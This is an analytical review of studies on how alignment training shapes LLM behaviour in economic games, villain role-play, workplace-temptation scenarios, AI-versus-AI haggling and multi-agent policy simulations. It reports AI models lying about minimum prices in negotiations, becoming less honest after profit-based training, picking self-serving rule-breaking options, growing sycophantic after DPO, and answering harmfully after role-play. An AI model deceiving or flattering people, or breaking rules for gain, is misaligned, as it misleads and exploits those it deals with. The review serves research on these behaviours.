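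Shapira and colleagues suggest that training suppresses the retaliation that people show in repeated games. Yet when Liu's models could see more of the past, the trained models reduced their cooperation more than the base models did. Both findings can hold, because Shapira and colleagues' finding is about how models expect people to behave, while Liu's is about the models' own moves. But the claim that alignment removes retaliation is too simple to explain how models play.

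Shapira and colleagues used only pairs of open-weight models, because the developers of closed models such as GPT-4o don't release base versions. The people in the study also played against language models, although most didn't know it.

### A wider test of prediction

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found the same loss of accuracy well beyond games. Its dataset, Psych-201, holds about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychological experiments. Base versions of Qwen, Llama and OLMo models predicted people better than the post-trained versions in almost every case. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. In the Qwen family, it grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, so the problem may be larger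 in current models than in the older ones that many studies used.

Binz and colleagues found a disadvantage for alignment-trained models in every area of psychology they examined, while Shapira and colleagues found an advantage in lotteries and one-shot games. The scoring could explain part of this difference. Suppose 70% of people choose option A, and one model gives A a probability of 60% while another gives it 99%. Both models correctly predict the majority choice. Binz and colleagues' score is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each person's actual choice, where lower is better. The first model scores 0.63 and the second scores 1.39, because it gave a probability of only 1% to the option that the other 30% of people chose. Correlation across many problems doesn't necessarily penalise such overconfidence.

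Overconfidence probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If trained models were merely overconfident, they should still have picked the most common human answer at least as often as base models, but Binz and colleagues found that they picked it less often. Adding details about the individual participant to the prompt, such as age, education and questionnaire scores, made almost no difference for either base or trained models.

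### How training can produce both stubborn fairness and obedience

Shapira and colleagues explain the effect of alignment with a formula from the theory of reinforcement learning. Suppose that training tries to raise the average reward of a model's answers, but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model. The best compromise between the two is

p_aligned ∝ p_base × exp(r/β)

Here p_base is the probability the base model gives to an answer, r is the reward for that answer, and β is the weight of the penalty. A smaller β lets training move the model further. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after multiplying each base probability by its factor, one rescales the results to add up to 1.

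In an invented example, a base model given a selfish prompt must choose between a fair and a selfish division, and it picks the fair one 20% of the time. If raters favour the fair answer by r = 1 and β is 0.5, the factor for the fair answer is exp(2), or about 7.39. Its weight becomes 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48, while the selfish answer keeps its weight of 0.8. The aligned model therefore picks the fair division 1.48/2.28, or 65%, of the time, despite the selfish prompt.

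Now suppose raters also reward the model for following the prompt, which adds 1.5 to the reward for the selfish answer under the selfish prompt. The net reward for fairness is then −0.5, and its factor is exp(−1), or about 0.37. The weight of the fair answer falls to 0.074, and the aligned model picks it only 8% of the time.

Under a neutral prompt, neither answer disobeys anything, so the reward for obedience makes no difference. If the base model picks the fair division half the time under that prompt, the invented example gives these results:

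| Prompt | Base model | Training rewards only fairness | Training rewards fairness and obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% fair | 88% fair | 88% fair |
| Selfish | 20% fair | 65% fair | 8% fair |

Training that rewards only fairness makes the model generous under both prompts and slightly reduces the effect of the word "selfish", from 30 percentage points to 23. When training also rewards obedience, the model is just as generous by default, but the same word changes its answer by 80 points. A fair default therefore does not reliably predict whether a model will resist a selfish instruction. A reward for convincing acting could have a similar effect when a prompt asks for a villain.

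The example also shows why the aligned model's answers alone can't reveal what training did. A model that picks the fair option 65% of the time might have started at 20% and received a strong push towards fairness, or started at 65% and received none. With both versions available, a researcher could calculate the push by comparing their odds:

r/β = ln(odds after training ÷ odds before training)

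In the first case, the odds of the fair answer rise from 0.25 to 1.85, and the logarithm of their ratio is 2. In the second, the odds don't change and the logarithm is 0. Repeating the calculation under a neutral and a selfish prompt would show whether training shifts the odds in the same direction under both.

The formula describes the ideal end point of one kind of training, and real training may stop well short of it. It also doesn't describe SFT, in which the model imitates examples and receives no reward. SFT accounted for most of the change in how strongly Liu's models reacted to a long history.

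### Values that developers choose and habits they don't

Developers can train a model to give more or less weight to other people's interests. *Social Priors* (2026) trained some models to be prosocial and others to be antisocial, then had them play a trust game. OLMo sent a stranger $3.40 after prosocial training, $2.30 with neither kind of training, and $1.10 after antisocial training.

The study's main results are less consistent. When the models knew nothing about the other player's past behaviour, the antisocial versions sent less money than the prosocial ones but more than the original, even though they expressed less trust in questionnaires. The other player's record could matter more than the training. After three exchanges with someone who had exploited them, both versions sent nothing. After ten exchanges with someone who had repaid their trust, even the antisocial models sent $7.30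 to an ordinary person, though only $3.70 to a person described as a user of an AI assistant.

Companies also publish how they intend their models to behave, as in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. These documents help in judging whether a model behaves as its developer wanted. But a developer can get an unselfish model without having asked for one, and the antisocial models' gifts show that even explicit training can fail to produce the intended behavior.

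Politeness may be one unplanned cause. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that RLHF may "over-correct for politeness", leading models to offer more than half of the money in an ultimatum game. A simple version of this idea fits poorly with Cook and colleagues' finding that several models offered less to the user than to "Player B".

A related tendency is *sycophancy*, or agreeing with the user too readily. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it through the training of OLMo-3-7B. The rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after the next stage. For part of the DPO data, the developers had automatically treated answers from a large Qwen model as better than answers from a very small one. This rule didn't consider whether an answer agreed with the user, but training on those pairs alone produced more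 sycophancy than training on pairs that a GPT model had judged.

A sycophantic model might give in too easily to a demanding opponent, which would look like generosity, but it would not necessarily be cooperative in general. Liu's experiment, in which cooperation fell on average after training, included the DPO version of OLMo-3-7B.

Later training doesn't reliably remove such habits. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked unintended behaviours that Tülu 3, another open model, had learned from its SFT examples. Some became stronger in later stages and others weaker, but they generally did not disappear. The researchers found no simple way to predict which would become stronger.

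Training can also narrow the range of a model's answers. A base model might exactly reproduce the spread in Fehr and Schmidt's dictator example, where 20% give nothing, 60% give less than half and 20% give half. If raters reward an even split by 1, a smaller gift by 0.5 and no gift by 0, the formula with β at 0.5 gives 45% even splits, 49% smaller gifts and 6% that keep everything. The selfish share falls from 20% to 6%, although the raters only mildly preferred sharing. These numbers are again invented, but the effect matters for any study that needs a realistic share of selfish participants, even if the average gift looks plausible.

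### What models had already learned from human text

The base models' results in Shapira and colleagues' study suggest that the models had already learned something from human text about how people negotiate. The base models in Liu's study chose the cooperative action in most rounds of the volunteer and assurance games without any training in how to behave. Human text is therefore a plausible source of some of the fairness that researchers attribute to RLHF.

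Human text contains plenty of selfishness too. But two versions of the same model both learned from it, so that text can't easily explain why they behave differently.

In an early study, *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models, now of historical interest only, on written scenarios structured like a dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma and similar problems. Among the models with instruction training, the larger ones more often recommended an equal split, cooperation and punishment in proportion to the offence, while size made little difference among the rest.

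Chan and colleagues see some merit in both explanations. Larger models may be better at picking up common patterns, including the many examples of fair dealing in human text. But the flat results for models without instruction training suggest that this training plays a crucial part. This evidence is weaker than a before-and-after test because it compares trends in two series of models. Some scenarios also encouraged generosity. In one dictator scenario that the researchers present as a good example, a rich man wants to share his wealth with an old friend in financial trouble.

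Chan and colleagues also gave the models roles. Telling the largest instruction-trained model to act as a game theorist sharply reduced equal offers and cooperation, and the effect was greater in later versions of the model. They suggest that further instruction training had improved the model's ability to play roles. Acting as a game theorist isn't quite the same as acting selfishly, but both should lead to the same choice in a one-shot dictator game or prisoner's dilemma.

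The latest version was harder to persuade. Chan and colleagues held 36 conversations in which it advised one of the people in a scenario, and its first recommendation was cooperative in 29 of them. They then argued against its advice, sometimes by saying that the other person was an enemy or couldn't be trusted, and it changed its recommendation in only 12 conversations. So the model's cooperative default could be difficult to change by argument and still disappear when the model was assigned a role, as in the last column of the invented example.

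## Playing selfish characters and partisan roles

In the economic games, a model acts selfishly by picking an option or naming an amount. A persona can also require the model to speak, scheme and react as a selfish person would. Simulated negotiations require both, because the participants have to argue as well as choose.

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to be Bad*, found that models play egoists and villains less convincingly than heroes. They attribute this to safety alignment, the part of alignment training that teaches a model to avoid harmful behaviour.

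### Scoring a performance

The Moral RolePlay benchmark uses characters and scenes from an existing dataset based on novels. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave each character a moral level and several traits, such as "loyal" or "deceitful", and the researchers removed scenes with too little background. They selected 800 characters in 325 scenes from 54,591 portrayals, with 200 characters at each of four moral levels.

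The prompt describes the model as an expert actor, then gives it a character's name, a profile and a scene. A model might play Jean Valjean as he decides whether to let an innocent man take his punishment, or the cruel young king Joffrey Baratheon as a hungry crowd surrounds his procession. Yi and colleagues framed the task as acting so they could distinguish weak performances from refusals.

Another language model acts as judge. It lists every way in which the character's words, actions or thoughts conflict with the assigned traits, and rates each fault from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score is

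S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the ratings, M is the highest single rating and T is the number of turns the character speaks. A character with five turns and two faults, rated 2 and 3, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.75 = 2.95.

### The drop at the egoists

| Level | Share of the full dataset | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 46.3% | 3.14 |
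| Egoists | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.6% | 2.62 |

The scores are averages over 18 models, some of which appear twice, with and without a reasoning step. They include Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4 and several Chinese models, and developers have since replaced most of them. The largest drop, 0.43 points, is between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, while the drop from egoists to villains is only 0.09. The pattern was the same whether the model was told that it was the character or that it was playing the role.

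A drop of 0.43 is fairly small. One more fault with the mildest rating lowers the score by half a point, so the average gap between egoists and flawed heroes is less than one minor fault. Three more turns add 0.45 points, which should offset the greater opportunity to make mistakes. If this bonus is too large and heroes speak more than egoists, some of the gap comes from length. Yi and colleagues don't report the number of turns at each level.

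They attribute the difficulty mainly to negative traits, which conflict with what safety training rewards. The trait counts don't fit this explanation well. The 200 flawed-but-good characters have 89 negative traits in total, the egoists have 514 and the villains have 934. The count rises by about as much from flawed-but-good characters to egoists (425) as from egoists to villains (420), yet performance drops almost five times as much in the first step as in the second.

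The benchmark's definition of an egoist includes being manipulative as well as self-interested, though a landlord can want a higher rent without deceiving anyone. According to the preprint version of Yi and colleagues (2025), 135 of the 200 egoists are manipulative, compared with 6 of the flawed-but-good characters. The drop may therefore have more to do with manipulation than with self-interest.

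### Scheming that turns into shouting

The preprint also gives the average penalty for each trait, with a higher number meaning worse performance. Among villains, the traits with the highest penalties are "hypocritical" (3.55), "deceitful" (3.54) and "selfish" (3.52). Yi and colleagues point out that these traits contradict the honesty and helpfulness that developers train for.

Loyalty contradicts neither, but models found it just as hard to play. Loyal villains had a penalty of 3.74, higher than any trait on that list, and even loyal paragons had 3.43, about the same as manipulative egoists. Each character has several traits, so a high penalty for one trait may come from another. Still, a theory of why models struggle to play deceitful characters should also explain their difficulty with loyal ones.

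A scene from a fantasy novel provides an example of a poor performance. Maeve, a queen skilled at manipulation, wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. In the novel she tries to seduce him, changing her shape to look like other women, and he turns her away. In Claude Opus 4.1's version, Maeve calls Erawan an "arrogant fool", and he becomes enraged and threatens to send her back in pieces. She also gives away the location of a key, which a schemer would have bargained with. The judge deducted 16 points. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, lost only 8 points. In its version, the two characters test each other with smiles and small provocations.

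Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises deceptive language more than ordinary aggression, but they did not test this. Manipulation may instead be harder to write than insults, because the model has to keep track of what each character knows and plan several lines ahead. The preprint's lists of the hardest and easiest villains give this explanation only weak support. Four of the five hardest have the "manipulative" trait, but so do three of the five easiest, including Begbie, the violent bully in *Trainspotting*. The hardest villain, John Beecham, the killer in *The Alienist*, doesn't have it.

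### Is safety training the cause?

Yi and colleagues support their explanation by pointing to Anthropic's Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety alignment. The four Claude entries ranked between 10th and 16th of 18 at playing villains, although they ranked near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes for the chatbot answers they prefer. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max took the two lowest places, and the study didn't measure how safety-aligned any model was.

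The drop in each model's score from paragons to villains is more informative because it accounts for differences in general acting ability. The average drop was 0.59 points. The four Claude entries dropped by between 0.64 and 0.81, which gives the explanation some support. However, Grok 4 Fast, which has no comparable reputation for caution, dropped by 0.72 without reasoning and 0.75 with it.

The evidence is weaker still for Yi and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning may make models overly cautious. In seven models that can answer with or without a reasoning step, the average score for egoists fell from 2.74 to 2.69 when reasoning was on. Nearly all of the fall came from Qwen3-Max, and the average for the other six models changed by less than 0.01.

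All of these models have already been through alignment training, so isolating its effect would require comparing them with their base versions, as with the games. That comparison should be easier here than in a dictator game, because continuing a scene from a novel is close to what a base model is trained to do. Several of the tested models, including DeepSeek-V3, have published base versions.

A base model would probably write less tidy scenes at every level, so base and aligned models should be compared on how far their scores drop from flawed heroes to egoists. If base models also lost about 0.43 points, alignment training would not be needed to explain the drop. If they lost almost nothing, alignment training would be the likely cause, but singling out safety training would still require testing the model after each training stage. Alignment training could even make models better at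 playing villains, if raters reward convincing acting more than niceness.

The finished models do seem able to identify what an immoral character values. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 answered a moral questionnaire as eight toxic personas. They consistently scored care and fairness low, even when they gave loyalty, authority or purity the highest possible score. Answering a questionnaire in character is much easier than sustaining a plot, so the problem may be in the writing.

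### Doubts about the judge and the novels

A judge with the same training as the actors might share their weaknesses. Yi and colleagues don't name the model they used as a judge or compare its scores with human ratings, and one of its criticisms looks wrong. The judge deducted 4 points from GLM-4.6 because Maeve impersonated Erawan's brother, which it called reckless and slightly out of character. In the novel's version of the scene, Maeve also takes on other people's appearance to get what she wants.

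Other studies give mixed evidence on how far to trust model judges. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), a GPT-5.1 judge's scores for role-play answers correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, almost as high as the annotators' correlation with each other (0.88). But agreement can depend heavily on the trait. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found correlations between people and model judges that ranged from 0.60 for guardedness to 0.14 for deference. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) also found lower agreement with people when the judge had no examples to learn from and was rating model-written text. A judge that rates heroic characters reliably may therefore be unreliable for scheming ones.

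A simple check would be to have the judge score the original dialogue from the novels. If the egoists in the novels also scored about 0.4 points below the flawed heroes, the problem would be in the judge or the trait labels, not the models' acting.

A lack of egoists in the training data is, on its own, a poor explanation for the drop. Egoists are more common than paragons in the full dataset, and villains are about ten times rarer than egoists yet score nearly as well. The quality of the examples could still matter. Novels often follow the hero's thoughts but show selfish characters only from the outside, which would give a model less to imitate. If that caused the drop, base models should show it too, because they were trained on the same novels.

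### Cutting corners at work

If safety training made models unable to act selfishly, they should also resist temptation in ordinary jobs. Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2026; not the team that measured Llama's gifts) tested this in *Uncovering Strategic Egoism Behaviors in Large Language Models* with SEBench, a set of 880 workplace scenarios. Each gives the model a role, a rule to follow and a reward that is easier to get by breaking the rule.

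In one scenario, a media editor receives an anonymous tip about contaminated baby formula. Publishing at once could win the editor a promotion, but the rules require verifying the tip first. Six of the seven options are self-serving, such as skipping verification or pushing an intern to publish and letting the intern take the blame. Nine models chose a self-serving option 68% of the time on average, ranging from 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 89% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

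These rates are hard to interpret, because a model that picked at random would choose a self-serving option six times out of seven, or 86% of the time. Only Gemini exceeded that rate. In the baby formula example, the seventh option is "other approach", so a model could choose to verify the tip only by picking a vague option over six concrete plans. The options also seem to come in a fixed order, with manipulative persuasion always first. Manipulative persuasion was the most common self-serving choice, at 26%, but some of those answers may reflect a tendency to pick the first option.

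A second experiment avoids most of these problems. Zhang, Ying and colleagues weakened or removed the reward in 150 scenarios and left the rest of each scenario unchanged.

| Model | Strong reward | Weak reward | No reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.7% | 65.7% | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.8% | 46.3% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.3% | 53.5% | 39.7% |

Removing the reward cut self-serving choices by 24 percentage points on average. The number of options was the same with or without the reward, so random choice can't explain the fall. The models were responding to a benefit that existed only for the role they were given.

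The exact rates are still doubtful. The researchers describe the 150 scenarios as a random sample, but with the original reward Gemini made self-serving choices in 67% of them, compared with 89% of the full set. The other two models also had lower rates in the sample. A gap as large as Gemini's is very unlikely to be chance, so the sample or the procedure probably differed in some way.

### Haggling over groceries

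Multiple-choice questions show which tactic a model prefers, but not whether it would use that tactic in conversation. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), two copies of a model haggle over groceries such as rice, bread and bananas. The seller has a minimum price, which it could get elsewhere, and the buyer has a maximum. They have up to six rounds, and in each round both send a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. If they never agree, both get nothing.

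The prompt contains the rules, the prices, a short persona, such as a market vendor who wants to make "a modest profit", and a request for a bargaining strategy that the other side won't see. It includes no instruction to be selfish or to deceive anyone. Some agents know both price limits, while others know only the range that the other side's limit falls in.

In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a minimum of $1.29 asked for $1.95, 51% more, and called it a "fair price". The word "fair" is vague enough to make that defensible. If the buyer's maximum were $2.61, for example, $1.95 would split the gain equally.

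In a clearer case, Claude Opus 4.7 played a bread seller whose minimum price was $1.32, but it told the buyer that it couldn't go below $2.30. The buyer, whose maximum was $2.64, paid $2.30, so the seller got 98 cents, or 74%, of the $1.32 between their two limits.

GPT-5.2 rated the agents' honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies, 2 means withholding information without misleading, and 4 means being helpful even against their own interest. When one side knew both price limits, that side's average score was between 1.01 and 1.26 for all five models, which included GPT-5.5 and a small Qwen model. The two Claude models scored lowest. GPT-5.2 was also one of the five, so it was partly judging itself. But it could see both price limits, so it could check a claim about a minimum price against the real one, whereas a judge has nothing comparable for checking whether Maeve is in character.

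Agents didn't get a better deal by misleading the other side. When a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller knew both sides' price limits and the buyer didn't, the seller got 29% of the available gain and the buyer got 70%. When the buyer had the extra information, the seller got 68%. With all five models, the better-informed side did worse, although standard bargaining theory predicts that it will do well. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think that the uninformed side opens with an extreme price and the informed side concedes. Another possible reason is that an agent that knows both limits can work out the even split and aims for it, while the other agent just haggles.

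The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model using its own share of the gain as the reward. In negotiations where the seller knew both limits, training it lowered its honesty score by 0.44 or 0.72 points, depending on the method. With the second method, the average price rose above what the buyer was willing to pay, so the buyer would have done better to walk away. Additional training can therefore make a model more partisan as well as nicer, even when deception is not explicitly part of the reward.

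### Why poor villains can be pushy sellers

Playing an egoist well means sounding selfish in every line, whereas bargaining for a seller means getting a higher price, which a model can do politely. After the profit training, one seller said it wanted "a fair price that benefits both parties" and asked for $7.00 for a bag of salt. They closed at $6.50, which was above the buyer's maximum of $6.17. A judge looking for a selfish character would find little evidence of one in the seller's statement, even though the price benefited the seller at the buyer's expense.

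Alignment training may also treat the two situations differently. Exaggerating a minimum price is ordinary haggling, and human text is full of it. A vendor who wants a modest profit doesn't look like a villain, so training that discourages cruelty might have little effect on sales talk. This is a conjecture, but it would explain how Claude models can be weak at playing villains and also get the lowest honesty scores in bargaining. (The two studies tested different versions of Claude, so the contrast is suggestive at best.)

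Limited skill could explain some of both results. Claude's Maeve gave away the location of the key, and the better-informed sellers made misleading claims but still got the smaller share. In each case the model tried to deceive or pressure the other side but did it badly, which looks more like poor strategy than a refusal to be selfish.

Playing a role can also make a model more likely to give harmful answers, however well it plays the role. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers asked Qwen 3 32B to play various roles and then asked it a harmful question in the next turn. The further the role had moved the model's activations from those of its usual assistant character, the more often it gave a harmful answer. The correlation was moderate (between 0.39 and 0.52), and some roles were harmless.

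A model that writes a feeble villain won't necessarily play a fair-minded landlord in a negotiation with several parties. A direct test would have one model play the same seller twice with the same price limits, described once as a ruthless egoist and once as an ordinary vendor. Scoring each conversation for how convincing the character is and how much profit the seller makes would show whether a more convincing egoist also bargains harder.

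## Simulating several parties with conflicting interests

In a stakeholder simulation, researchers describe several parties and their interests, and the simulated parties take turns speaking. The output is an agreement or an account of who disagrees about what. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) describes two examples from city planning. In one, models playing residents with different daily needs discussed how to allocate land. In the other, simulated residents commented on a plan while a planner model kept revising it.

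Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, divide a simulation into an environment, agents and rules. An agent is a function that takes in a message, m, and the current state of affairs, s, and returns an action:

a = f(m, s)

When one model plays every party, all the parties share the same f. Only the persona, p, differs:

landlord's action = f(p_landlord, m, s)

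tenant's action = f(p_tenant, m, s)

If the model favours even splits and the personas don't override this, both simulated parties will tend towards an even split. *Artificial consensus* is agreement that comes from such a shared tendency rather than from the interests given in the prompts.

A shared lean can enter at every step.

| Step | What happens | How a shared lean can enter |
|---|---|---|
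| Roles | Researchers describe each party and what it wants | The model fills gaps in every description with the same idea of a reasonable person |
| Options | Researchers or a model write the proposals | One proposal may appeal to the model whatever role it plays |
| Turns | Each party reads the others' arguments and replies | The same arguments convince the model in every role |
| Memory | The program shows each party some of the earlier discussion | The format may encourage every party to settle, or to hold out |
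| Ending | A rule or a moderator decides when the talks are over | A moderator that likes agreement may see it too soon |
| Result | A person or a model sums up the positions | A summary may leave out objections that remain |

Some simulations use a model as the moderator. *Finding Common Ground* (2025) simulates a formal decision conference in which a moderator agent starts the discussion and keeps participants on task as they repeatedly go through the stages.

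A fuller persona leaves fewer gaps for the model to fill. Xia and colleagues found that simulated tenants matched real survey answers more closely when their personas included the burdens and benefits that tenants saw in a renovation than when the personas gave only demographic details. But better personas can help only to a limited extent if the same arguments still sway the model in every role.

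### An invented example: the landlord who gives in

The figures in this example are invented. A city wants landlords to insulate old flats and proposes letting those who do so raise a current tenant's rent by up to $40 a month. The work costs the landlord $70 a month per flat and saves the tenant $50 a month on heating. The cap doesn't cover new leases, and a new tenant would pay $150 a month more than the current one.

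In the simulation, the landlord objects to the cap in the first round. In the second, the landlord calls $40 a fair compromise and accepts it. The tenant, who is $10 a month better off, also accepts, and the planner gets a report showing all three parties in favour.

A landlord who cared only about money would not have accepted so easily. The landlord loses $30 a month by keeping the tenant under the cap, but gains $80 by replacing the tenant. The table shows what this landlord would do under four versions of the policy.

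| Policy | Gain from keeping the tenant | Gain from replacing the tenant | Landlord's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap alone | −$30 | $80 | Renovate and replace the tenant |
| Cap and a $40 subsidy | $10 | $120 | Renovate and replace the tenant |
| Cap and a ban on ending the lease | −$30 | Not allowed | Don't renovate |
| Cap, subsidy and ban | $10 | Not allowed | Renovate and keep the tenant |

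Because the simulated landlord gave in early, the planner would underestimate the opposition. Landlords who lose $30 a month on every flat have good reason to lobby against the cap or find a way round it. The planner would also think the policy more acceptable than it is, since this landlord can tolerate the cap only by ending the tenant's lease. And the tenant would appear to need no protection, because the landlord gave in before threatening to do so.

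A more stubborn landlord would have been more useful, because the planner could have offered a subsidy, seen that the landlord still preferred a new tenant, and arrived at the fourth version of the policy.

Some real landlords would accept the cap out of decency, or to avoid the trouble of finding a new tenant. A simulated landlord may accept it too, if the persona or the data behind it gives a reason. But if the model would have made the same concession in any role, the planner is wrong to treat it as evidence about landlords.

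### One model for every perspective, or seven

*Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) measured how strongly simulated parties converge in 120 policy debates. In each debate, three "champion" agents each argue for one policy option. Each champion writes a position paper, criticises the other two options and answers criticism of its own. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate and rank the options. Each evaluator has a value perspective, such as security, tolerance of risk or practicality, and none sees another's ranking.

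One scenario is about child welfare, and the options are intensive family support with frequent home visits, placing children outside the home, and standard practice with large caseloads. The other is about expensive housing, and the options are rent control, looser zoning with incentives to build, and public housing paid for by new taxes.

Sela's main measure is *first-choice concentration*. If v is the number of evaluators who put the most popular option first, then

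concentration = (v − 7/3) ÷ (7 − 7/3)

Seven votes spread evenly over three options would give each option 7/3, so the formula measures how far the result is from an even spread. If all seven agree, concentration is 100%. The most even split possible, 3–2–2, gives 14.3%. (The paper prints the formula with 7/3 rounded down to 2, but its results fit the unrounded version.)

In the baseline, one small model, Mistral 7B, played all the champions and evaluators. Sela then gave each of the seven evaluators a different model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and also used different models for the champions. The average votes in the table follow from the reported concentrations.

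| Scenario | Models | Concentration | Average votes for the top option, out of 7 | Most frequent winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | One | 70.9% | 5.6 | Intensive support, 25 of 25 runs |
| Child welfare | Seven | 46.1% | 4.5 | Intensive support, 32 of 35 runs |
| Housing | One | 46.0% | 4.5 | Public housing, 23 of 25 runs |
| Housing | Seven | 22.9% | 3.4 | Rent control, 15 of 35 runs |

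Using different models took about one vote from the top option in each scenario. In the housing debate, this changed the usual result from an easy win for public housing to a close contest with rent control.

Sela gives two causes of artificial consensus. The first is *shared inductive bias*, the preferences and habits of reasoning that agents running on one model have in common. The second is *debate capture*, in which an evaluator abandons its assigned perspective because the majority's arguments sound more convincing.

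The housing scenario shows the clearest sign of a shared bias. When Mistral 7B played every role, public housing nearly always won. In the mixed group, Mistral played only the champion for public housing and the evaluator with the practical perspective. That evaluator chose public housing in 91% of runs, while the other perspectives mostly favoured rent control or looser zoning. The baseline result may therefore reflect a bias in Mistral towards public housing. But Mistral's votes were also the most consistent in the mixed group in both scenarios, so another model playing all seven evaluators might have produced less concentrated results. Running a baseline with each of the other models would show whether Mistral is typical.

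Evidence of debate capture comes mostly from earlier designs that failed. When evaluators could reconsider after reading summaries of each other's criticisms, they switched to whichever option nobody had criticised. In a later version, a single opposing argument was enough to sway them. When they reread only their own reasoning, none changed its vote in ten runs. Sela concludes that models of this size either keep their position entirely or give it up entirely.

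Sela also rewrote the child welfare options to make them equally appealing, and concentration hardly changed. This makes the wording a less likely cause. Sela takes it as confirmation of debate capture, but evaluators read a debate in every run, so the experiment can't separate the debate's influence from a bias they already had. Asking them to rank the options without a debate would show whether they had that bias.

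Some of the agreement on child welfare may be genuine. The intensive programme offers each family more help, as Sela acknowledges, and people with quite different values might also prefer it. Concentration measures how much the evaluators agree, but only a comparison with real people could show how much agreement to expect.

Evaluators can also disagree because of the models they run on rather than the perspectives they were assigned. Three of the evaluators had the same security perspective but ran on different models. In the child welfare debates, Gemma 2 consistently chose established methods, while a Qwen model trained for programming often drifted into arguments about performance. These differences can't have come from their assigned values. The same could be true of evaluators with different perspectives, so a planner might mistake a difference between DeepSeek and Mistral for one between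 efficiency and practicality. Sela notes that separating the effects of model and perspective would require testing each model with several perspectives.

Sela tried to correct for evaluators that strayed from their assigned perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4 read each evaluator's reasoning, without its ranking, and scored how well the reasoning reflected the assigned values. Giving higher-scoring evaluators more weight lowered concentration to 40.8% for child welfare but raised it to 26.6% for housing, because the two highest-scoring perspectives on housing both favoured looser zoning. The weighting changed which option won in 19 of the 35 housing runs. Sela recommends reporting results with and without the weighting, since a gap between them shows that the models represent some perspectives less faithfully than others.

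### Do models always compromise?

In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) found that simulated negotiations nearly always ended without a deal unless the agents kept a particular kind of notes. This suggests that models do not always compromise.

Five agents, one of them a public authority, negotiate a regulation for up to 15 turns. Two of the three scenarios concern limits on trading by banks, with the industry divided in one and united in the other. The third concerns who should lose electricity in an emergency. Each agent has ranked objectives and red lines. On its turn, it supports, opposes, concedes, counters or exits, and gives a short reason. The prompt includes a warning that the authority will decide any issues still open after the last turn.

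A fixed rule, rather than a model, classifies how each run ends, based on the moves in the last ten turns. A compromise requires at least 30% of those moves to be concessions, made by at least two agents. A consensus requires at least 80% of them to be support or concessions, as must every move in the last full round. If neither condition is met, the authority decides, and the run counts as ending without agreement.

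Andric compared three conditions. In the first, agents had no private notes. In the second, they used the model's built-in reasoning mode. In the third, they kept a *ledger*, a private notebook that they rewrote every turn under five headings: their own concessions, the others' concessions, the current state, an assessment of their opponents and the open issues. The table shows how many of 45 negotiations ended in agreement.

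| Model | No notes | Reasoning mode | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | Not available | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Without the ledger, 314 of 315 negotiations ended without agreement. With it, 141 of 180 succeeded.

The reasoning mode could make the discussion look much healthier without changing how it ended. In the electricity scenario, DeepSeek's agents softened their positions in 14 of 15 runs and never followed the same sequence of moves twice, yet every run failed. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counterproposal on every turn of every run. A researcher who checked only whether the conversation was varied would have approved of DeepSeek and rejected GPT-5.2. (When Andric repeated the DeepSeek runs with more room for output, 2 of 45 ended in agreement.)

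Several further tests, most of them on Gemini, narrowed down what made the ledger work. Agents still failed to agree when they had more room to write, notebooks with other headings or space for free-form thoughts. They also failed when the program gave them a summary of who had softened their position. Removing the word "concessions" from the ledger didn't stop agents from compromising, so the word itself isn't the cause. The ledger seems to work because the model writes its own record of the negotiation. Andric suggests that this helps it recognise when a deal is close, but the tests don't show how.

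### The scripted negotiators

One objection is that the agents had no reason to settle. If the authority will decide anyway and a failed negotiation has no penalty, holding out may be sensible. In the scenario with a divided banking industry, Andric replaced the models with simple programs to answer this objection.

| Program | Agreements in 15 runs |
|---|---|
| Makes a counterproposal every time | 0 |
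| Concedes only after someone else softens, until a weak fallback near the end | 0 |
| Supports a deal once enough others have softened | 7 |
| Concedes more readily as the deadline approaches | 14 |

The last program concedes on turn t with probability (t/15)^β, where β varies between agents from 0.5 to 3. If β is 1, the probability is a third on turn 5 and two thirds on turn 10. A version with random errors reached agreement 13 times, as did a mixed group of programs.

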